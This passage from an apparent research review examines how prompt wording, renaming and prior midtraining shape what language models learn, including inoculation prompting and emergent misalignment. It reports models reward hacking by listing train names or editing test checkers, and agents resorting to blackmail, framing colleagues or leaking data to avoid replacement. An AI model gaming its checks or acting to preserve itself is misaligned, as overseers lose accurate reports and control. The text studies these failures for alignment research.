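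Supervised training on about 15,000 correct responses did less well than reinforcement learning. It came close with about 39,000 correct responses, as many as the reinforcement learner had produced. It did as well or better with about 138,000 responses, as many as the learner had produced in total. Most of the additional responses had wrong final answers, but they may still have contained useful steps.

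In the best mixture, 90% of the responses came from the model already trained by reinforcement. Supervised training therefore largely reproduced what that model had learned, so the result doesn't show that supervised training could have done as well on its own.

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare solution methods. Their theory covers a very simple network and questions with several correct answers, each reached by a different method. Under supervised training, the network copies the frequencies in its data, so it neglects methods that seldom appear. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, and the network starts with no preference among the methods, so it learns them all equally. A pretrained model, however, starts with preferences, and reinforcement may strengthen them.

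Some of the gap may also reflect how models present their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, a supervised model scored 1.1% and the reinforcement learner scored 45.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring software probably failed to recognize many of the supervised model's answers.

These experiments test transfer from mathematics to other subjects, not from one wording to another. They weaken the general claim that supervised training only memorizes, but they don't show whether more data would have helped the model that Lin and colleagues trained with fixed names. If all 138,000 examples used the same names, the model could still learn the task without using the names' definitions.

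### Scoring an answer under new names

Renaming can also expose a flaw in the reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars, and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

A simple scorer checks whether the model's answer gives every train the right label. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains, "train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound", passes this check without stating any rule. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task.

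The other scorer gives all the trains and cars new names before checking the same answer. Write *B* for the facts of the puzzle, *H* for the model's answer and *f* for the renaming. Logic doesn't depend on what things are called, so

*H* and *B* imply a label exactly when *f*(*H*) and *f*(*B*) imply the renamed label.

The renaming scorer uses *f*(*B*) but leaves *H* as the model wrote it. A rule about red cars mentions no particular train, so *f*(*H*) = *H* and the two scorers always give the same result. A list that mentions train0 passes the original scorer but fails the renaming scorer, because that train is now called t1. An exact re-encoding would also rename the train in the answer, and the list would pass again.

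Genuine rules earn full reward under both scorers, but lists of names also earn full reward under the simple one, so replacing one scorer with the other changes which answers are optimal. Renaming the trains in the prompt wouldn't help, because the model could copy the new names into its list, so the scorer has to use names that the model hasn't seen.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in whether a simple check or a renaming check supplied the reward. For the copy trained with the simple check, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500, its answers earned about 3.5 points more out of 10 under the simple check than under the renaming check. For the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The team ran each version only once, but a gap this large that keeps growing for half the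 run is unlikely to be noise.

Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini gave no name-based answers at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. GPT-5 nano gave 368 and GPT-5 gave four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models gave none. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, although they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The Olmo models provide firmer evidence because Olmo 3.1 had the same training as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but with a longer reinforcement stage. Olmo 3 gave no name-based answers and Olmo 3.1 gave 13.

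The renaming scorer catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list the exact colours and lengths of each eastbound train's cars. That answer would pass both checks without giving a general rule for which trains are eastbound.

### Loss of skill or a different goal

A low score after a change of wording can have several causes. In one game, the 780-million-parameter agent of Aissi and colleagues switched back and forth between two actions four times before continuing the task, which looks like confusion. The Sokoban model that kept using the old names was competent, and its goal was still to solve the same puzzle. Neither case is goal misgeneralization. The name lists in the train puzzles aren't either, because the simple scorer rewarded them.

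None of these experiments required agents trained on different wordings to choose between two goals that had always coincided in training. The rewordings also did not change what the rewarded behaviour meant, whereas a prompt that excuses a behaviour might.

BabyAI-Text could provide such a test. During training, the room description would always list the object named in the goal first, so an agent could learn to go either to the named object or to the first object listed. One group of agents would train on tagged prompts and another on prose until both succeeded equally often. Each group would then see new rooms, described in its own format, with the named object listed later. If tags make the goal easier to pick out, more agents in the tagged group than in the prose group should go to the named object.

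By the earlier calculation, such a test could need dozens of agents per format. Aissi and colleagues used only five per condition, and their experiments still took 17,200 GPU hours.

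## Training prompts that change the meaning of a rewarded behaviour

Some changes to a prompt leave the rewards alone but alter what a rewarded response implies about whoever gives that response. For example, a programmer who tricks an automatic test is cheating, unless the test's owner asked people to look for weaknesses. A scorer that checks only whether the test passes gives the same reward in both cases. Renaming the moves in Sokoban, by contrast, doesn't change what the puzzle is about.

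Language models trained on the same behaviour can generalize very differently depending on what the training prompts ask for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, from earlier work by Betley's team. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also misbehaved on unrelated topics, for example by lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Betley's team also trained models on the same code with prompts in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models showed almost no broad misalignment in standard tests.

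### Permission to exploit the tests

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it involved no rewards. In reinforcement learning, the narrow bad behaviour is often reward hacking, like the lists of names in the train puzzles. In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that such behaviour is acceptable or requested, then remove that instruction at test time.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect. Every prompt described two ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In some runs, they added one of two inoculation prompts. The first told the model that its only goal was to satisfy the grading script. The second asked it to exploit flaws to help the developers check their training environments, and described this as helpful, aligned behaviour.

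This is a same-reward reframing. Let *x* be the coding problem, *c* the added instruction and *y* the model's response. The scorer computes *R*(*x*, *y*), which does not depend on *c*, so a response earns the same reward with or without the instruction.

Jose and Stastny trained five models per condition and averaged ten misalignment scores for each model. Eight scores came from conversations in which another model played an auditor and probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In the other, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

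The models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Those trained without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned as they learned to hack, while those trained with one stayed about as misaligned as models that never learned to hack. According to Jose and Stastny, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that models hacked but did not become broadly misaligned when a system prompt framed hacking as acceptable.

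Inoculation prevented a modest rise in the average score. Excluding the blackmail scenario, the score rose from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after training without inoculation. Jose and Stastny report statistical tests across runs for models first trained on documents approving of hacking, but not for the comparison between ordinary and inoculated hackers.

This experiment is close to the strict test. The two groups had the same scorer, algorithm and problems, and both learned to hack. But two differences remain besides the meaning of the instruction:

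- **Amount of learning.** Under GRPO, a model learns almost nothing once all its responses to a problem earn the same reward. A model that hacks readily from the start reaches that point after fewer useful updates, which could leave it less misaligned whatever the instruction meant.
- **Distance from training to test.** If both groups face the same test prompts, the inoculated group also has to cope with the loss of an instruction that it saw throughout training. A fairer comparison group would train with an unrelated instruction and lose that too.

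### A replication without a clear benefit

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiments with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny say this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In the two workplace scenarios, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, though Golechha and colleagues call their results less clear than Anthropic's.

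| | Jose and Stastny | Golechha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.3, 70 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters |
| Runs | Five per condition | One per prompt |
| Added instructions | Two that permit or request hacking, or none | Two that permit or request hacking, two that forbid or condemn it, one neutral, or none |
| Misalignment measures | Auditor's conversations and two workplace scenarios | Six tests, including versions of the same scenarios |
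| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, told to count only clear malice, deception or self-interest |

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the smaller model had little misalignment to prevent. In a similar run without inoculation, it averaged 4.3% misalignment across the tests. The experiment also penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and Golechha and colleagues later found that removing this penalty could produce more misalignment. The wording of the prompts probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams took theirs from the Anthropic study.

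A single run per prompt is also weak evidence. In another part of the study, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, and the difference between two prompts could easily be smaller than that gap. The replication therefore doesn't show whether inoculation helps small models, and it doesn't contradict the result for the larger one.

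### Hacking with and without the prompt

Inoculation can also affect whether a model keeps hacking after training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both their answers and the program that checked them. A response counted as reward hacking if it passed the check but did not solve the original puzzle.

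Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models with a prompt that described a loophole in the check and its result. The models exploited the loophole almost 100% of the time with this prompt and almost never once the researchers removed the prompt. The prompt didn't call the behaviour acceptable, so a large difference between behaviour in training and at test doesn't require moral permission. The researchers conclude that the exploitation depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalized the behaviour.

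Early in training, inoculation reduced the share of puzzles that one of the models solved without hacking, and this share only partly recovered. That model had previously imitated about 15,600 responses from a stronger model, of which 1.2% contained hacks. Removing those hacks before the imitation stage worked better. The model then hardly hacked and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares inoculation prompting with penalties for responses that a monitor flags as hacks. The experiments train Qwen3-4B on a coding task where it can overwrite the tests, and on medical conversations where part of the reward is for agreeing with the user. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking, although results varied between runs. Because penalties change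 the rewards and inoculation doesn't, comparing the two doesn't test the effect of presentation.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) adds a training penalty when the model's word-by-word predictions of the prompt drift from the original model's, but leaves the reward and the environment unchanged. Hacking stayed under 3% in three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. How a model represents a task therefore seems to affect whether it learns to hack, even when the text of the prompt is the same.

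### Removing one habit and keeping another

The first experiments on inoculation prompting used supervised fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals, which the prompt didn't explain, but later answered in English.

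Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on code that passed the given tests without solving the general problem. They added a request for this kind of code to every training prompt. When they removed the request after training, the models wrote correct solutions.

In supervised training, the wording of the prompt matters a lot. Tan and colleagues found that only prompts whose meaning fitted the unwanted trait worked. Jose (2026) found in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* that more complex traits needed more detailed prompts. In one case, the only prompt that worked was based heavily on the instructions used to generate the training data. Mallen contrasts this with Anthropic's reinforcement learning results, where general prompts were enough.

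One possible reason is that a model trained by reinforcement generates its responses with the inoculation prompt in its context, so the prompt has already helped to produce whatever behaviour earns reward. In supervised training, the responses usually come from another source, and a general prompt may not account for them.

Inoculation may also suppress a bad behaviour without replacing it with a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) found that inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction in a test where users made false claims about greatest common divisors.

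### Two explanations

One explanation is that the prompt changes what the behaviour implies about the model's character. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a programmer is malicious. A malicious programmer would exploit a flawed test half the time, and an ordinary one would do so 1% of the time. After seeing one exploit, the observer should raise the chance of malice to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%.

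If the test's owner had asked for exploits and both kinds of programmer would comply half the time, the chance would stay at 1%. The numbers are invented, but training may work in a similar way. A pretrained model has learned from human text that cheating often goes with other bad behaviour, so rewarding it for cheating may strengthen a malicious character unless the prompt gives an innocent reason to cheat.

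A member of the project gives a slightly different account in the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the Wichers paper. The team originally thought the instruction worked by keeping the rewarded behaviour obedient. The project member now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not need to strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

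The other explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns partly to the training prompt, which is absent at test time. Suppose that, as in the corridor example, the model has one weight for misbehaving in general and another for misbehaving when the training prompt is present. Each weight supplies half of the learned tendency to misbehave, so removing the prompt halves that tendency, whatever the prompt meant.

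If the designer instead rotates through ten wordings of the prompt, each with its own weight, about 91% of the tendency remains when the model sees none of them. The calculation is the same as for ten training levels in the linear control problem. So this explanation predicts that an irrelevant sentence would also suppress misbehaviour, and that varying the wording would weaken the suppression.

### Irrelevant and reworded prompts

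Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested both predictions in seven supervised training set-ups, each with a trait to keep and a trait to suppress. In the set-ups on medical advice and insecure code, the trait to keep was the narrow behaviour in the training data, and the trait to suppress was emergent misalignment. The irrelevant prompts included facts about honey and Venus. The table shows how strong Riché and Warncke judged the evidence to be for three effects.

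| Training data | Inoculation weakened both traits | An irrelevant prompt weakened a trait | Rewording restored a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | Strong | No, the opposite | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Reward hacking in simple tasks | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
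| Online arguments | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Short coding problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In some set-ups, merely switching from one ordinary system prompt to another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment, so part of the apparent benefit of inoculation can come from the change of prompt.

Rewording the training prompt did not clearly show which of the two explanations is right. When training data paired French with a playful style, thousands of rewordings restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other set-ups, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait. The second explanation predicts this, but varied wording might also make it harder for the model to learn that the prompt accounts for the trait.

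Some prompts also caused a problem by asking for exactly the behaviour in the training data. A model that already follows such a prompt has little left to learn, so the prompt can prevent learning altogether. Reinforcement learning may have a similar shortage of useful updates.

The experiments used fairly weak models and one seed per result, so small differences between prompts may be noise. Riché and Warncke's view combines parts of both explanations. They conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly acts on the unwanted trait, and that the model probably learns to show this trait only under the training prompt.

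### Putting the prompt back

Restoring the training prompt at test time is another way to separate the explanations. Broad misbehaviour should stay low if the prompt kept the model's character from changing, but return if the prompt only confined it to one context.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour often returned. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt saying that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The fine-tuned models misbehaved when given this prompt again, which is weak evidence by itself because the prompt describes a malicious assistant. But the models also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

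The earlier result with legitimate requests for insecure code also needs qualifying. When test questions resembled those requests, GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models. A legitimate reason can therefore greatly reduce misbehaviour in ordinary tests but leave some that appears when the test resembles training.

In another experiment, the training data contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When given the answer format from these examples, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The team then trained models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when given the format alone, but did so almost every time when the prompt was included again. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters"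 could also trigger the persona, so the models seem to have responded to the prompt's general form as well as its meaning.

These effects were weaker when training more closely resembled reinforcement learning. The team trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When tested with the same prompt, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, neither a similar but harmless prompt nor an opposite one caused misalignment.

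Keeping the written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. Under the training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 models gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when trained with the reasoning and 6.3% when trained without it. The reasoning can include an innocent motive, such as giving a wrong answer because the user wants one. This fits the first explanation, since the model learns the motive along with the behaviour.

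These differences may help explain why Anthropic's models, which wrote their own responses and reasoned before answering, had 75% to 90% less emergent misalignment with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic tested its models without the training prompt. Their own experiments all used supervised training, so they don't show how much misbehaviour would return in models trained with reinforcement learning.

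*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports evidence for the first explanation. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that elicited the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts, so the change of context can't explain the whole benefit. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

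Neither explanation accounts for all these results. A more direct test would use reinforcement learning with four kinds of training prompt: neutral, permissive in one fixed wording, permissive in many wordings, and irrelevant. All groups would need similar rewards and a similar amount of useful training. The test would compare each model's behaviour with and without its training prompt, and give the untrained model the same prompts to see what they elicit without training. If the meaning of the permission matters most, varied wordings should protect about as well as the fixed one, and the irrelevant prompt should do little.

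Other methods are designed to keep the benefit of inoculation without leaving misbehaviour tied to a prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives the inoculation prompt only to training examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples receive neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt. The model is therefore trained on good behaviour alongside many of the cues that might otherwise trigger bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a removable component and reports fewer unexpected triggers.

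### Changing the prompt between steps

A designer can also train a model on a response using a different prompt from the one that produced it. In recontextualization, which Dubiński and colleagues attribute to Azarbal and colleagues (2026), the designer collects responses to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if it had written them in response to prompts that permit misbehaviour. The aim is a model that behaves well even when its instructions would let it misbehave.

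| Method | Prompt while responding | Prompt while learning | Prompt at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Neutral |
| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Neutral or permissive |

Changing the prompts after the responses have been generated can lose the advantage of reinforcement learning. Anthropic also took finished episodes of hacking, edited the prompts to permit it, and fine-tuned a model on the result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, that model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent. Those responses contained hacks, whereas recontextualization starts with responses to prompts that discourage hacking.

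Evaluation-conditioned training deliberately uses a model's tendency to tie behaviour to its prompt. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of whoever is judging it. At test time, the label describes a better judge than any in training.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. When the test label asked for unbiased writing, models trained with correct labels were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for models trained without labels and 49.4% for models trained with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result shows that extra text alone did not help. However, the original model scored 82.0%, so training with correct labels undid only part of the damage from the slanted data.

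The second experiment used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, which had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned *s*, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the judge was swayed. The label described how easily the judge was swayed, and at test time it described a judge who could not be swayed at all.

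| Training labels | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Unlike inoculation prompts, the correct labels carried information about the incentives. If *s* is equally likely to take any value in its range, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so without labels the expected reward favours neither. A model with correct labels can learn to reject wrong answers whenever *s* is below 1, and the test only requires extending this rule to lower values. Even so, three of the nine models with correct labels never learned to resist the user's wrong answers.

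## How earlier training changes what a model learns from the same data

Most of the experiments so far present a task in two ways to the same kind of learner. An experimenter can also keep the task and its presentation fixed and vary the learner's earlier training. In the text version of the 2×2 grid, an experimenter could train one of two language models on documents in which banks hire burglars to test their safes, then have both models play the burglar story. Both would get the same prompts and rewards, but they would start with different associations for the word "burglar".

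In simple cases, changing how the data is encoded is equivalent to changing the learner's starting weights. In the earlier linear regression example, training on rotated inputs *UX* from starting weights *w*₀ gives the same predictions as training on the original inputs *X* from starting weights *U*ᵀ*w*₀. Random Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotation has no effect on average. A pretrained model's weights lack this symmetry because the model has learned what particular words mean.

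In the fork task, earlier training can determine which cue an agent learns to follow. Suppose the two cues have equal scale, and earlier training has left a weight of 0.5 on the light and 0 on the bell. While the cues agree, every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap of 0.5 remains. When the weights add up to 1, they are 0.75 for the light and 0.25 for the bell, so the agent follows the light if the cues conflict. An agent that started with the opposite weights would also learn to find the reward, but would follow the bell in a conflict.

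### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Midtraining is training on selected documents between general pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used it to teach models a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They wrote two specs with the same preferences among cheeses, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained the preferences as a result of valuing affordable things and the other as a result of valuing American things.

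The team generated documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each set. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same conversations about cheese. To find out which value each model had adopted, the team measured how often it expressed that value on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and then given only general instruction training, without the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. The team used four training seeds.

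Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, approximately repeated this experiment on six models. They pointed out that pro-American documents could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, they calculated

*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, cheese) − *T*(documents, no cheese) + *T*(no documents, no cheese),

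where *T* measures how strongly a model expresses the value. The result is positive only if the documents make more difference when the cheese conversations follow them. For Llama it was 0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability, while for Mistral Nemo it was 0.01 and 0.20. Across both values and all six models, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. With only one seed per result, this suggests an effect that is real in some models but small and inconsistent.

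### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on agentic misalignment, which is harmful action by a model working as an agent, usually to protect itself or its goals. In their tests, a model handles a company's email, reads that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement.

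| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also let Qwen2.5 reach a similar level of misalignment with about a fortieth as many fine-tuning conversations. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment with or without the documents.

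The reasons in the spec also mattered. After training on a spec that listed five rules without explaining them, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. This fell to 2% when the spec also explained the values behind the rules, and to 12% when it instead added a similar length of more detailed rules.

The models in the cheese and email experiments learned by imitating given responses, so those results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy has some basis, because rewards, like demonstrations, can be consistent with several different reasons for the same behavior. But reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which already reflect its earlier training.

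### A few examples that conflict

Baines and colleagues ran a more controlled test in an invented shipping world, where the model assigns trading runs to crews. It can follow a charter that shares out work by fixed rules, or choose the cheapest crew to increase profit. The team trained three versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents that supported the charter, supported profit, or were unrelated to either. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train all three versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

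The table shows how often each version followed the charter when the two rules disagreed. For the last two columns, the team replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured a single rule.

| Documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples fitted both rules, the documents largely decided which one the model followed. But 164 examples favouring profit removed most of that effect. The charter model answered questions about the charter equally well before and after those examples, and endorsed it about equally often, so a conversation with the model would not have revealed the change.

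The fork task suggests why so few examples make a difference. Only episodes in which the cues conflict can change the gap between the two weights. If 2% of episodes put the reward on the bell's side and the light on the other, least-squares training will, with enough training, move the weights towards 0 for the light and 1 for the bell, whatever their starting values.

The agentic results were less fragile. Baines and colleagues reproduced the low misalignment rates for Qwen2.5, then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning responses with ones that violated the spec. Misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the model previously trained on the documents, compared with 65% in a model without that training.

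Training on documents can also affect how often a model follows rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrate. After training on examples of five charter clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the remaining two 53% of the time if it had also been trained on documents about them, and 19% if it had not. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

### The same test with rewards

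Baines and colleagues then replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, using a form of GRPO on assignments where the charter and profit favoured the same crew. This is close to a strict version of the reversed experiment, since the prompts and rewards were the same and gave no reason to prefer either rule. The team used Gemma-4-26B and added the weight changes from midtraining to the public chat model instead of repeating its instruction training.

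After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents gave this model a 34% advantage over the control in following the charter. After reinforcement without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the documents helped moderately before reinforcement and slightly less afterwards. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The charter model was trained on 190 million tokens and the control on 50 million, so the comparison is imperfect, but both training methods started from the same two models.

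One possible explanation is that reinforcement enlarged a preference for profit that the models already had. A small calculation shows how this can happen even between methods that earn equal reward. Suppose a model uses method A 30% of the time and method B 20% of the time, both always succeed, and everything else it tries fails. Each method has a score that determines its probability, and a policy-gradient update changes that score in proportion to

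*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *p*ᵢ is the method's probability, *r*ᵢ its reward and *r̄* the average reward. Method A's score rises 1.5 times as fast as B's, only because the model tries it more often. By the time the model succeeds 95% of the time, it uses A about 70% of the time and B about 25%. With further training, B's share keeps shrinking.

### Reinforcement amplifies formats from pretraining

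In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models they had pretrained themselves. The pretraining data included three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognizable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The team then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

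A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections soon wrote almost every answer in the TinyGSM format. Its success rate on first attempts rose most during this switch. But by the end of training, it was slightly less likely to get at least one of 64 attempts right, which suggests it had lost some useful variety. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some answers in ordinary language.

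The format a model mostly used after reinforcement learning depended on its pretraining data. One model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times and initially used its format for 62% of answers, compared with 28% for TinyGSM. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and reinforcement moved it to that format. The difference in accuracy could explain this result, because in the calculation above a common method becomes less common if it succeeds less often than average. Another model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It started with a similar mixture of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate, but reinforcement moved it to OpenMathInstruct1 and left it with lower final accuracy. The calculation doesn't explain why this model moved to the less accurate format.

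The preferred format also depended on model size. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same three collections came to prefer ordinary language, even though it initially used that format least often and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. GRPO also favoured one format but was less stable than PPO, while repeated supervised training on the model's own correct answers produced only a mild shift.

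These experiments show that the same questions and rewards can produce different behaviour after different pretraining. However, the models differed in how they wrote their answers, and every format served the goal of solving the problem. *MidTool* (2026) found a difference in competence in new situations. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned faster during reinforcement learning if they had midtraining on tool use. The two groups later earned similar rewards, but the midtrained models still did better on other tool-use tests.

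### Documents that excuse reward hacking

Inoculation prompts give a model an innocent reason for reward hacking during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn that reason before reinforcement learning, so the training prompts could stay the same. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing a world in which developers value reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One was a magazine essay dated 2035 on how the industry had come to welcome it. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then ran reinforcement learning in the same coding environment as their prompt experiments.

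The documents led the model to describe reward hacking more favourably, rely on the invented facts when planning related work, and often keep its view throughout a debate with another model. It also rated its own hacking responses as better behaved.

After reinforcement, however, the model was more misaligned than one that had never read the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36 (*p* = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs). Some of the gap existed before reinforcement, because reading the documents had raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in the blackmail scenario from almost 0 to about 0.9. Leaving out that scenario makes the effect of reinforcement clearer:

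| Model | Before reinforcement | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When the team fixed the flaws in the coding tests, reinforcement raised the score of the model with documents to only 0.334, so most of the increase with the flawed tests came from learning to hack. The documents also made the model start hacking sooner, but this probably didn't give it more practice. Nearly every response eventually hacked successfully with or without the documents, which left GRPO with little to learn from.

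Diluting the documents with more ordinary text did not remove the misalignment that appeared before reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompts still helped the model trained on the documents, although one of the two prompts worked unreliably.

### Adding an association or overriding one

Jose and Stastny also produced roughly 19,000 documents, or 59 million tokens, in which AI systems that hack their rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. When a model trained on these documents then learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often. Learning to hack without the documents hardly changed how often the model gave such reasons, and training on the documents without learning to hack did not produce the increase. Because the later stage was reinforcement learning, this is more direct evidence than the cheese experiment that earlier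 training can affect what a model learns from the same rewards.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but, at this scale, can't override an old one of similar depth. A pretrained model has seen far more text that links cheating with other bad behaviour than their documents could counter. This explains why the documents failed to prevent misalignment, but not why misalignment rose four times as much. They suggest that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break, which is plausible because a document can hardly argue that reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment without mentioning the two together.

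The two sets of documents differ in other ways besides the age of the association. One set was meant to prevent a change in how a model acts across many scenarios, and the other to cause a change in the reasons it gives when it answers ethical questions. As Jose and Stastny acknowledge, the documents that excused hacking also added a new association, between hacking and helpfulness. A cleaner test would use a single association. The experimenter could teach a model that hacking goes with consequentialism, then try to remove that link with an equal number of contrary documents before reinforcement. If this failed too, the problem would be that associations are hard to remove in general, not that those from pretraining are especially strong.

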